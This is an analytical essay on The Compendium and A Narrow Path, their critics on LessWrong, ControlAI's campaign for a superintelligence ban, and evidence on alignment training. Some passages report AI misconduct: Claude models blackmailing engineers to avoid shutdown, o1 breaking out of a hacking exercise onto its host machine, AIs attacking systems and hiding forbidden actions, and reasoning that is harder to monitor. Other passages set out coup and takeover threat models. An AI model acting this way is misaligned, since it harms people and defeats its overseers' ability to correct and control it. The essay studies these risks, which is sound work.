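# The Compendium and A Narrow Path: two 2024 documents for halting superintelligence

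## Who wrote the two documents, for whom, and what they asked of readers

*A Narrow Path* and *The Compendium* are long documents published online in October 2024. Both predict that superintelligence, AI that outperforms people across a general range of tasks, would end in human extinction, and both call on governments to stop its development. *A Narrow Path* is a three-phase policy plan for officials and legislators. *The Compendium* argues to a general audience that the world needs such a plan.

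Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced the plan *A Narrow Path* on 7 October on the web forum LessWrong, where two of the three post under usernames. Andrea Miotti founded and directs ControlAI, the nonprofit whose staff wrote the plan. *The Compendium* followed later that month, credited to Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Miotti, who belonged to both teams. Leahy and Alfour work at Conjecture, an AI company in London. They discussed the document on podcasts, including the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024) on 22 November and Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025) the following March.

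Both teams posted their work on LessWrong for criticism. The forum is about human reasoning in general, but its regulars have argued about extinction from AI for well over a decade, so its readers knew the subject and were hard to please. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues wrote a post, which drew a long comment thread, asking readers who disagreed to say where in the argument they stopped being convinced, and promising to keep revising.

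Four terms recur in both documents. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is slippery even within the post that announced *The Compendium*: Leahy and colleagues first gloss it as AI that exceeds human intelligence, and a few paragraphs later as AI that can do every task a human can do on a computer. The later gloss is their working sense. It matters because AI research is itself something people do on computers, so an AGI of this kind could take over the work of improving AI. Superintelligence is the next step up, and some definitions set the bar very high: ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a later campaign page, has it as AI smarter than all of humanity combined. "Godlike AI" is *The Compendium*'s own term for systems so far beyond even this that people would be powerless against them. Alignment, finally, means making an AI system pursue the goals, preferences and principles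 that people intend. (One LessWrong commenter thought that last notion too vague and too hard to verify to be of any use.)

Leahy and colleagues wrote *The Compendium* for readers with no technical background or prior knowledge of AI. They said that most of its points had appeared elsewhere, but that nobody had put the whole worldview in one place. *A Narrow Path* takes the risk of extinction as given, so policymakers who doubt it need to read *The Compendium* for the argument. Miotti and colleagues ask what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave a stable international situation. They propose national prohibitions first, then international institutions, and finally AI under human control.

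Much of the plan in *A Narrow Path* comes from *Taking control*, a 2023 paper by Miotti and Wasil. That paper made three main proposals: a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, a multinational consortium to do the most advanced research, and a duty on companies to show that a system is safe before they go ahead with it. It also proposed a kill switch for emergencies. *A Narrow Path* includes all of these measures and arranges them in phases. The cap becomes a set of compute thresholds, and the consortium becomes GUARD, a joint international research body.

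### The call to action

*The Compendium* ends with a list of things its readers can do, grouped under civics, communication and coordination. A commenter called Akash was glad to see a list at all, because people who doubt that the AI companies' own safety policies are enough often say they don't know what else to do. But Akash thought the list did not fit the stakes. A document that presents AI as the most important issue in the world, and nearly everyone else as handling it wrongly, should not in Akash's view conclude that the remedy is to "post on Twitter and talk to your friends". Akash also questioned whether anybody would leave a good research job for that.

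Akash thought Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks were better role models. All three were first known for technical work on AI, but Akash believed they had recently achieved far more by speaking to the public and to governments than by doing research. Akash could also think of about ten less famous people who had left technical research within the past year to help policymakers understand the risk.

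One of the authors replied that the team had drafted a section on this question of how civics, communication and coordination add up to preventing extinction, but had cut it at the last minute because they could not get the point across in time for the first version. The author mostly conceded the other points, saying that the list was for newcomers, that people who already knew the field should get in touch directly, and that a second version should include bigger projects. Akash had also raised taking jobs in government. The author, speaking personally because the five disagree about governance, called this good and necessary, with caveats.

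The cut was damaging because it removed the pages that would have explained how an evening of letter-writing connects to an international halt to AGI. Without them, readers have to take the connection on trust.

### How hard to push

Several commenters made different requests about persuasion. One reported that relatives and friends nearly always react to the extinction claim with disbelief. They picture an AGI as humanlike and cooperative, and want a special reason why it would do anything so extreme. This commenter asked for an early admission that the claim sounds crazy and that reasons are coming, not a full rebuttal on page one. An author declined, answering that such hedging makes writers sound more uncertain and defensive than they are, and that the team did not want to start on the defensive about claims it thought well supported.

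The two may have been addressing different points. A writer can acknowledge a reader's disbelief and still be completely confident.

A commenter also objected to the prologue, which mentions "machines of hateful competition" and uses the old saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing. The commenter pointed out that a machine is more likely to be indifferent than hateful, that indifference is enough to cause extinction, and that the saying encourages readers to think the authors see AI developers as villains. Readers who get that impression may decide the authors don't understand the situation and stop reading. The team replied that the adversarial tone was deliberate, that the rest of the document is calmer, and that they would wait for more feedback to see whether the tone put people off.

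The longest of these exchanges was about the introduction's opening sentence, "A few million years ago, something very strange happened", which leads into the growth of the human brain. A commenter estimated that this would turn away roughly 40% of Americans, along with any politician who depends on them, and said the point (triple a chimpanzee's brain and you get far more than triple the impact) could be made without it. Another commenter called this naive popularity-seeking, because evolution is true and people should argue from true premises. A third agreed that the premises should be true, but said there are more than enough true arguments for the danger of AGI, so a writer can honestly leave some out and perhaps ought to write several compendiums for different audiences. The defender of the sentence allowed that you probably don't have to talk a creationist out of creationism before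 explaining AI risk, but said that arguments picked for their effect on an audience lose their connection to the reasons that convinced the writer, and that readers notice.

Nobody in this exchange had tested their claims. Even if 40% of Americans reject evolution, they would not necessarily put the document down, and the advocate of tailoring admitted to having no solid model of how they would react. The closest thing to evidence came from a former creationist, who advised leaving the sentence in. This person wrote that most religious conservatives deny that human extinction is possible, so they need an entirely different style of argument, which other organisations are better placed to make. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that deleting the sentence would gain little.

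A harsher critic thought the whole effort was misdirected. The critic argued that people don't talk about alignment because they have heard the arguments and found them unconvincing, so a better-written version would change nothing. The critic also said the authors lacked the political ability to get what they wanted. Unlike the dispute over evolution, this was a prediction, and ControlAI was about to test it.

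### The sources behind A Narrow Path's introduction

A more exacting commenter on *A Narrow Path* asked whether each factual claim at the start of its introduction rested on reasoning or a reliable source. The commenter used LessWrong's "simulacrum levels", in which a speaker at level 1 tries to describe the world accurately, at level 2 chooses words for their effect on the listener, and at level 3 chooses them to show membership of a group. From a skim, the plan seemed to the commenter to be around levels 2 and 3.

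The first claim is that recent history shows people can create AI to rival humanity. Its footnote cites a March 2023 *Scientific American* article whose writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The checker thought the claim was probably true but failed it, because they considered an IQ test an odd way to measure the best AI systems and no support for so large a claim.

The next statement is that companies publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if". The checker passed it based on two references, an essay by the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive and an OpenAI announcement of research grants. A second commenter concluded that the claim looks simply untrue, because the essay's byline states that it was written in a purely personal capacity and both texts are full of phrases like "I expect" and "could arrive".

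The introduction also puts the cost of superintelligence at only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to "reasonable estimates" by companies and third parties, but gives no source. The checker could think of one forecast in which companies might be willing to spend about $100 billion, but that doesn't show the sum would be enough. The checker again allowed that the claim could be true.

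The last claim, that world leaders, scientists and industry figures have acknowledged the risk of catastrophe or extinction, mostly held up when checked. Its footnotes cite remarks by Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, two well-known open letters, a warning from Sam Altman of OpenAI, and a report commissioned by the US State Department. In the checker's view, that report falls far short of recognition of the risk by the US government.

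Two of the four claims failed the check. The checker rated this about par for advocacy, below most writing on LessWrong, and better than *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay of the same year. The check covered only the introduction, and later chapters might supply the missing sources. Another commenter rightly added that a writer can omit a reference and still be trying to describe the world. Both claims failed because of poor sourcing. The more serious fault is in a claim that passed, where the authors attribute to companies a certainty that the cited texts do not contain.

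### From document to campaign

ControlAI then built a campaign on the plan. Its Direct Institutional Plan has two steps: design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from lawmakers to journalists, and ask each to take a public stance. ControlAI wants lawmakers to

- ban the deliberate development of superintelligence;
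- prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking;
- make companies demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities;
- license advanced AI development.

Anyone can take part by contacting their representatives. National laws come first, and enough of them should build pressure for a treaty. This is roughly the argument that *The Compendium* dropped.

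The British campaign began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Within three months it had more than 20 supporters there, and by December 2025 it had more than 100, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported that the organization had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026, along with more than 90 US congressional offices. Miotti and Leahy both testified at hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

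*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest assessment. They count 125 British signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work, and roughly half of the previously uncommitted politicians they met went on to sign. The two writers rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. Both are sympathisers, and they disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

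That ranking depends on which legislators are counted. About half of the Westminster signatories are MPs and the rest are peers, so ControlAI signed up about 46 MPs in sixteen months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign in the same comparison, signed up 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is also 35 a year, and the People's Pledge for a referendum on the EU signed up 87 in twelve months. But ControlAI started with a far less familiar cause. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

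Half of those briefed signed, which is still many more than the harsh critic on LessWrong would have predicted. But the text they signed is milder than *A Narrow Path*. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but it doesn't include a ban.

The requests became more demanding in 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The test has moved from intelligence to loss of control, so a regulator would not have to measure a system's intelligence but would have to judge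 what it could do if it escaped human control.

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a full ban drafted by ControlAI. The bill would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, restrict precursor technologies, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. (Five days earlier in Washington, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had announced a similar bill that would also temporarily pause advanced AI, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.) More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), which suggests that much of the earlier support extends to a full ban.

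lgonza counted 314 meetings about AI between ministers at the British technology department and industry or other groups from late 2024 to the end of 2025, none of them with ControlAI. The government will not back the ban, though Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it is "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support.

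## The Compendium's argument from the AGI race to extinction

*The Compendium* makes its case as a chain. Put together from the summary by Leahy and colleagues and from the chapters, it has six steps:

1. Progress in AI depends on resources more than on insight. Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, so the best guide to what machines will do next is how quickly their capabilities have been rising.
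2. Rich companies, led by people with an ideological commitment to AGI, are racing to build it, because they believe that whoever gets there first will hold extreme power. Big Tech backs them, and governments soon will.
3. AGI, once it exists, takes over AI research.
4. AGI then scales quickly to superintelligence and on to godlike AI. An AI about as smart as humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months.
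5. Godlike AI reshapes the world without regard for people, who are powerless to control it. The model here is the Holocene extinction, the wave of species losses that humans have caused since the last ice age.
6. Only alignment could prevent this. It needs Nobel-level breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that resist scientific understanding, and there is probably too little time.

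The Compendium states some of these steps more confidently than others. It calls the speed in step 4 possible, and only "suspects" the shortage of time in step 6. Step 6 also depends on step 4. If getting from AGI to godlike AI took thirty years, alignment researchers could get a lot done, and step 6 would need a different argument.

Step 2 is the least disputed. Even people who think AGI is largely a fantasy give much the same history of the ideology behind it, according to the Buddhism and AI Initiative, which drew on both camps for its *Timeline of the AGI Movement*.

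Step 1 is in tension with The Compendium's claim that the barrier to entry is low and falling. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that working at the frontier takes ever more resources, while matching a level that somebody has already reached gets cheaper. The commenter thought the riskiest moment is the first time anyone reaches a level, when nobody has experience of the dangers. This correction helps the campaign, since a government can regulate a handful of companies with enormous clusters far more easily than thousands with small ones.

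Readers were less sure about the leap in step 4, which *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent by forbidding AIs from improving AIs. One thought a sudden jump was possible but said that *The Compendium* assumes it without stating so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a century of technological progress happening in a few years. That would still overwhelm most institutions, but people would have years to react instead of weeks. Another reader agreed that a very fast transition would be dangerous and asked how anyone could gain time after AGI. If the West tried to gain time by getting ahead, it would be racing China, perhaps without a long enough lead. The reader found no answer in *The Compendium* and hoped for one in *A Narrow Path*.

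### Checking the numbers

*The Compendium* says that electricity is the most likely obstacle to further growth, and that data centres training modern AIs use up to as much electricity a year as 1,000 average US households. A commenter calculated that this figure is over a hundred times too low. An average household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 1.23 kilowatts. xAI's cluster in Memphis, which has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws about 150 megawatts, as much as more than 121,000 households.

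The commenter guessed that the team had meant the energy used in one training run. Meta's Llama-3-405B took about 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations at roughly 3.75 × 10^-12 joules each, or 41 million kilowatt-hours, which would supply 3,800 households for a year. The figure falls to 900 households, close to 1,000, only if you use the original GPT-4, which took half as many operations, assume it ran on newer chips than it did, and leave out the energy used by the machinery around the chips. The team promised to check the maths and correct it.

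The other number concerns chess. To show how hopeless it is to compete with a superior mind, *The Compendium* puts the odds of a player rated 1200 against a grandmaster rated 2500 at "1 to a million", and against the best chess program, at 3600, at essentially zero. Chess ratings use the Elo formula, in which the weaker player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the gap in ratings. With a gap of 1300, 10^3.25 is about 1,778, so the expected score is about 1 in 1,800. (A draw counts as half a point, so the chance of an outright win is somewhat lower.) But a gap of 2400 gives 10^6, which is a million. The team seems to have attached the right number to the wrong opponent.

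Neither error affects the argument. The true power figure makes electricity a tighter limit, which supports step 1, and a player with one chance in 1,800 is still almost certain to lose. A mistaken comparison of training costs for the early language model GPT-2 doesn't affect the argument either. The team admitted to mixing up two sizes of model, comparing $43,000 for the large version in 2019 with $20 for the small one today. The large version now costs about $250, so the price fell roughly 170-fold, not 2,000-fold. The errors do damage trust, however, since lay readers can't catch such mistakes themselves.

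A critic's deeper objection to the chess comparison was that chess is perfectly predictable, while the world is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors can ruin a forecast, even for an extremely powerful AI. This is true, but it also applies to the AI's opponents. Chance would narrow the gap between them, as dice do in backgammon, but would not close it.

### From power to extinction

Step 5 drew the heaviest criticism. One reader argued that the Holocene analogy supports the opposite conclusion, because as people became more intelligent they began to value animals, set up zoos and nature reserves, and started work on bringing back the mammoth. The reader added that outsiders see a weak argument as evidence that there is no strong one, and thought the team should instead show that superintelligence would disempower people and might have reasons to kill them.

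History supports the pessimistic reading of the analogy. A commenter replying to kpurens in *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* noted that our species is the last of perhaps a dozen humanlike ones. It displaced every other highly social ape with a brain above about 400 cubic centimetres that had evolved since our line split from the chimpanzees'. Humans created nature reserves only later, for the species that remained. But both readings establish only that a weaker species survives at the discretion of a stronger one. Neither shows what an AI would want, and the analogy fails on that point because people train AIs, whereas mammoths had no part in shaping human values.

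In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried to estimate what odds such comparisons can support. Depending on how they are combined, the starting probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and most of the comparisons do not support a probability above 50%. These odds are high enough to worry about but much lower than *The Compendium* predicts. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with historical cases. Because these cases were chosen for having gone wrong, they are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

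Another reader could not find the argument that godlike AI would be indifferent to humanity. The chapter on catastrophe ends with the question of why it would be, and leaves the answer to the next chapter, which instead explains why alignment is hard. An imperfectly aligned AI might have values only slightly off, and today's chatbots have learned human values well and mostly act on them, so the argument also needs to explain why a small difference would become lethal as the AI grew more powerful. A third reader thought that the document contained no detailed argument for extinction and that the team should admit this in the summary. The team conceded that several people, mostly very technical ones, had found this part too thin, and said they were working on it.

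This is the weakest part of the argument. Steps 1 to 4 could all be correct and people could still end up with a godlike AI that looks after them, or one that keeps them like zoo animals, which the reader who asked about small differences thought quite likely.

### Generals and copies

*The Compendium* bases step 5 on the general principle that the powerful control the weak, who can fight back only to the extent that the powerful aren't really so powerful. A critic replied that the US military doesn't overthrow the civilian government, even though nothing could physically stop it. The critic added that people have far better tools for shaping AIs than for shaping generals, whose childhoods they can't control and whose minds they can't read or edit.

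A defender of the principle replied that "the US military" is made up of many agents, who would have to coordinate to stage a coup. Generals don't try because they know that if they ordered their troops to storm the Capitol, their subordinates would report them to military police.

In response, another commenter asked why the same thing wouldn't restrain AIs. A billion copies of some future model would also have to organise, escape detection and hold on to power afterwards. Capable AIs would have lawful ways to achieve their goals, so they might never need a coup.

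People who found this too reassuring replied that copies of a model share nearly the same values and that a developer can make the same change to millions of them at once, so it makes more sense to treat them as one agent than to treat a nation as one. They also argued that property and law rest partly on people needing each other's work. If AI labour became so cheap that human labour was worth nothing, the owners of the AIs, or the AIs themselves, would gain little by trading with people and might gain by taking their land. They added that expecting AIs to respect norms even when breaking them would work better assumes that somebody has nearly solved alignment.

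The point about copies is the strongest of these. A lieutenant with other loyalties can stop a general's coup, but an army of copies has no such lieutenant. Uniformity does have one advantage that nobody in the exchange mentioned, which is that most of what testers learn about one copy holds for the rest. The commenter who expected lawful AIs had also conceded that artificial minds would come to hold most of the world's wealth and power, and hoped that people could enhance their own minds or keep a place through law, custom and trade. So the exchange gives reason to doubt a sudden coup, but much less reason to doubt that people will lose control. Whether they also die out depends on what the AIs value.

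### Does safety training carry over?

*The Compendium* dismisses most current safety training as "whack-a-mole" because developers train away each bad behaviour as it appears, which teaches a system not to show the behaviour without removing its cause. One reader asked what this was based on, since models do seem to apply such lessons in new situations. Another cited three papers from autumn 2024, including one of their own, which found that models that refuse to explain how to do something harmful will often do it if given the tools. The first reader replied that one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had refused in 85% of cases.

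Anthropic later found the same gap between talking and acting in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use, and they compared remedies.

Researchers tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very like those in the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate dropped to about 3%. The method that worked best used quite different examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training on these matched the best result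 from test-like examples while using one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

The results also support a guess by the reader who had asked about small differences in values. The reader wrote that language models could slip into the role of a rogue AI from science fiction because they learn to play characters before they learn to be assistants. Kutasov and colleagues found more misbehaviour when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and concluded that the model was treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

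So "whack-a-mole" fairly describes training on the test, but not safety training in general. It is less clear how far the better methods generalise. In December, seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

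Moving to godlike AI would change the setting much more than any of these tests do. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to a program that learns to recognise forks. Most safety tests are like showing the program a similar fork from a familiar angle, while going from chatbot to running the world is like showing it a two-pronged wooden fork from underneath a glass table. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that a smart agent tends to notice when it is being stupid, because it fails to get what it wants, but it has no such reason to correct what it wants. If that is right, an AI's capabilities could improve without its alignment improving too, which is close to the argument missing from step 5.

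Several people who are fairly happy with today's models still hold views close to step 6. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for Anthropic staff, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* estimates that the work is perhaps 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time. Kutasov and colleagues also call the alignment of superintelligent models unsolved.

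### Preschoolers and Einsteins

Having AIs do the alignment research could save time. *The Compendium* objects that people would still have to check it, and compares them to "preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins", who would need years to verify a single breakthrough. A commenter expected something more gradual, like smart scientists reviewing the work of somewhat smarter ones. The smarter scientists would have to reveal all their thinking as they go, and the reviewers would test them in a huge range of extreme situations.

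Step 4 mostly determines which picture is right, since slower progress keeps reviewers closer in ability to the systems they review. But the commenter's version also requires the systems' reasoning to stay visible, and Lindsey reports that it is becoming less so. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

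Researchers could instead look inside the model, an approach called interpretability. *The Compendium* is dismissive of this work and claims that companies can use it to race faster, though a commenter could find no argument for that claim. Since then, two leading teams have scaled back their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more immediate problems, and Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year. These changes support the doubt about whether full understanding would come in time, but they don't show whether interpretability helps companies race.

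*The Compendium* also argues that alignment is too hard because humanity would first have to agree on what it wants, and cultures disagree about immigration, the role of the state and morality itself. A commenter proposed aligning AIs to a constitution, with procedures for settling conflicts and amending the text. There is now some evidence that a written document can help shape a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification before their usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on the specification. However, models do not absorb the intended values completely. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks and when they asked what "you" think. Somebody also still has to write the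 constitution, which raises the same political disagreements.

### The case against company safety policies

*The Compendium* is just as critical of AI governance. It calls the prevailing approach the reactive framework because this approach responds only after a dangerous capability or harm has appeared, whereas society usually demands safeguards for risky technologies before anyone gets hurt. Its main example is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a company commits to having safeguards in place when its models reach stated levels of capability.

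A commenter objected that RSPs are proactive, because a company defines each level and its tests before any model reaches it, and safeguards are due when a model reaches the level, not when somebody suffers harm. This correctly answers the complaint that RSPs wait for harm, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the burden of proof. An RSP lets a company continue until a test shows danger, while *A Narrow Path* would require the company to demonstrate safety first.

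The team also argues that a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable incident, would not bring governments together, because people dispute such thresholds just as AI crosses them. Its example was the response to reports that OpenAI's o1 model had been deceptive. Commenters called the example misleading. They said critics had questioned the reports because the evaluators had induced the deception in a test of what the model could do. The team said it would reread the sources and probably change the passage. The commenter who had defended RSPs added that Washington was already taking AI fairly seriously without a warning shot.

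Another complaint is that companies can rewrite their own rules. The same commenter thought they should do so as evidence comes in, as long as they are open about it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of safety goals the company has met or substantially changed, is an example of such openness. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It declared the goal met in October, three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and publishing this doesn't change who decides. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA accepts that voluntary measures can move faster than regulation, but warns that competition may compromise them and that companies may lack the legitimacy to decide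 for whole populations.

The charge of hypocrisy against Anthropic held up worst against criticism. *The Compendium* quotes the company as saying that it generally doesn't publish "this kind of work", to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities, and calls its release of a leading model a contradiction. The commenter quoted the rest of the passage, which shows that "publish" refers to research. In it, Anthropic also says that it held back the first Claude in 2022 and released it once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. Those later sentences would have supported a fairer criticism, because a company that gave this reason for releasing one model should explain why it releases others that advance the frontier.

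## Phase 0 of A Narrow Path: prohibitions and licences

Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* would replace company promises with law. It aims to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence for 20 years. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function". Policy proposals are often too vague for anyone to tell whether they would be enough. With a number, planners can suppose every measure is in force and ask whether superintelligence would still arrive within 20 years. Miotti likened this to working through a mathematical proof.

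The exact figure of 20 years matters less. Miotti expected superintelligence in 3 to 15 years if nobody intervened, and wanted to allow for slow governments and projects that overrun. According to Miotti, people who know how long it takes to build institutions tend to think 20 years is too short.

ControlAI also condensed the plan into briefs for lawmakers. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is for any country, and a second version is for the United States.

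### Four conditions

Miotti and colleagues start with a ban on AIs improving AIs. Miotti considers it necessary because, without it, a system could get around every other safeguard by rewriting itself or helping to build a successor without those limits. These changes would also happen too fast for people to follow.

A Narrow Path also requires that AIs be unable to escape the environment in which their developers run them. Miotti's example came from September 2024, when OpenAI described how its model o1 had handled a broken hacking exercise. The model gained access to the machine hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that instead. It never left the server, and people dispute whether this was an escape. Miotti wants outside inspectors, not the company, to settle such disputes.

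The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked whether companies would prevent escapes anyway, since no hedge fund wants its trading system to break the law. Miotti answered that an AI with more access is more useful, so companies have a short-term reason to grant it. Under the plan, a company would have to show that its system cannot escape, and abandon the system if it could not remove or contain that ability. ControlAI's brief goes further and would let the regulator forbid access to outside systems "even with authorisation" if it judged that access unsafe. That could cover much more ordinary cases than the o1 example, such as an assistant that reads its owner's email.

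The third condition bans unbounded AIs, meaning systems whose abilities the developer cannot state in advance. Engineers work out how much traffic a bridge can carry before they build it, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do after they train it, sometimes a year later. Miotti contrasts such models with a program that looks for cancer in scans and with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because their developers can be confident that neither will start hacking. A general system could also pass if the developer could show, for example, that it had learned no chemistry and could not work any out from the rest of its training data.

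But Miotti also said that nobody had yet bounded a general system. Read strictly, this condition would have banned every general-purpose chatbot on the market in 2024, a much larger demand than a ban on superintelligence. In practice, a developer would need a safety case, a reasoned argument that the AI will not use particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The rule's strictness depends on what evidence the regulator accepts. The American brief, also called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, does not clarify this and contains an obvious slip that legislators would need to catch. It forbids these systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, taken literally, permits only the systems that fail the test.

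Finally, *A Narrow Path* would prohibit AIs from surpassing people at general tasks. An AI as capable as a person could do AI research, which could start the rapid growth in AI capabilities that *The Compendium* predicts.

### A script and a chatbot

A ban on AIs improving AIs could easily cover ordinary programming, because engineers routinely use software to build software. Miotti and colleagues therefore coined the term "found systems" for AIs that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation rather than by writing code. The ban applies to found systems that improve other found systems.

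The ban allows developers to improve a chatbot by running a hand-written script that deletes duplicate pages from its training text. A programmer chose every rule in the script, so it is not a found system. ChatGPT's developers wrote the program that trained it, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which that program adjusted repeatedly to reduce the model's errors. Because nobody chose those weights, ChatGPT is a found system, and the ban prohibits using it to help build its successor.

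Now suppose an engineer asks ChatGPT to write the same script. The code might be identical, but a found system would have helped to develop another. Docker put a very similar case to Miotti, who did not give a firm answer. The ban is meant to stop GPT-4 from helping considerably with GPT-5, and using an AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development is clearly fine. Courts would have to decide the cases in between. Miotti also exempts AI that designs chips, although better chips speed up AI development too. An inspector could not tell from the finished code whether a person or an AI wrote it, so enforcement would depend on records of how a company's staff use AI.

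A LessWrong commenter thought this condition did not belong in the plan because it would block few dangers that the other three conditions miss, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. Miotti and colleagues answered that the definition limits the ban to a very small subset of AI activity and leaves most innocuous software untouched. The commenter replied that the rule was still fairly onerous, since nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, runs on weights found by optimisation.

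The definition covers nearly all useful AI, but the ban applies to only one use of it, so a lawyer who drafts a contract with ChatGPT breaks no rule. The burden falls mainly on companies that build AI, and it depends on how much of their research AI does.

### What the ban would forbid in 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing a great deal of that research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If the ban ended that help, Anthropic's progress would presumably fall most of the way back to the earlier pace.

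OpenAI gave figures for its own staff the same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

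The ban would almost certainly forbid agents from monitoring the training of a new model, and from writing or running experiments on how to train one. It is less clear whether agents could write serving code, which can make a finished model cheaper to run without changing what it has learned. OpenAI's researchers could keep their hand-written tools and still use AI to take minutes, but they would have to do most of the remaining work themselves.

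Defenders of the ban can no longer say that it would affect few activities inside the leading companies. The objection that the condition addresses little extra danger is also weaker, because the acceleration it is meant to prevent is now large enough to measure.

Enforcement looks feasible in one respect, because a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on AI for each researcher has records an inspector could audit. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A regulator would need a legal right to see such evidence and would have to keep it secret.

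The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a milder policy called "pacing". Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its computing power and staff towards new applications of AI, or towards research that makes further automation safer. Companies could keep doing much of what they do today. But pacing begins only after automation has reached a dangerous level, so it has the weakness that *The Compendium* finds in every reactive framework. It also relies on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

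### Computing power in place of intelligence

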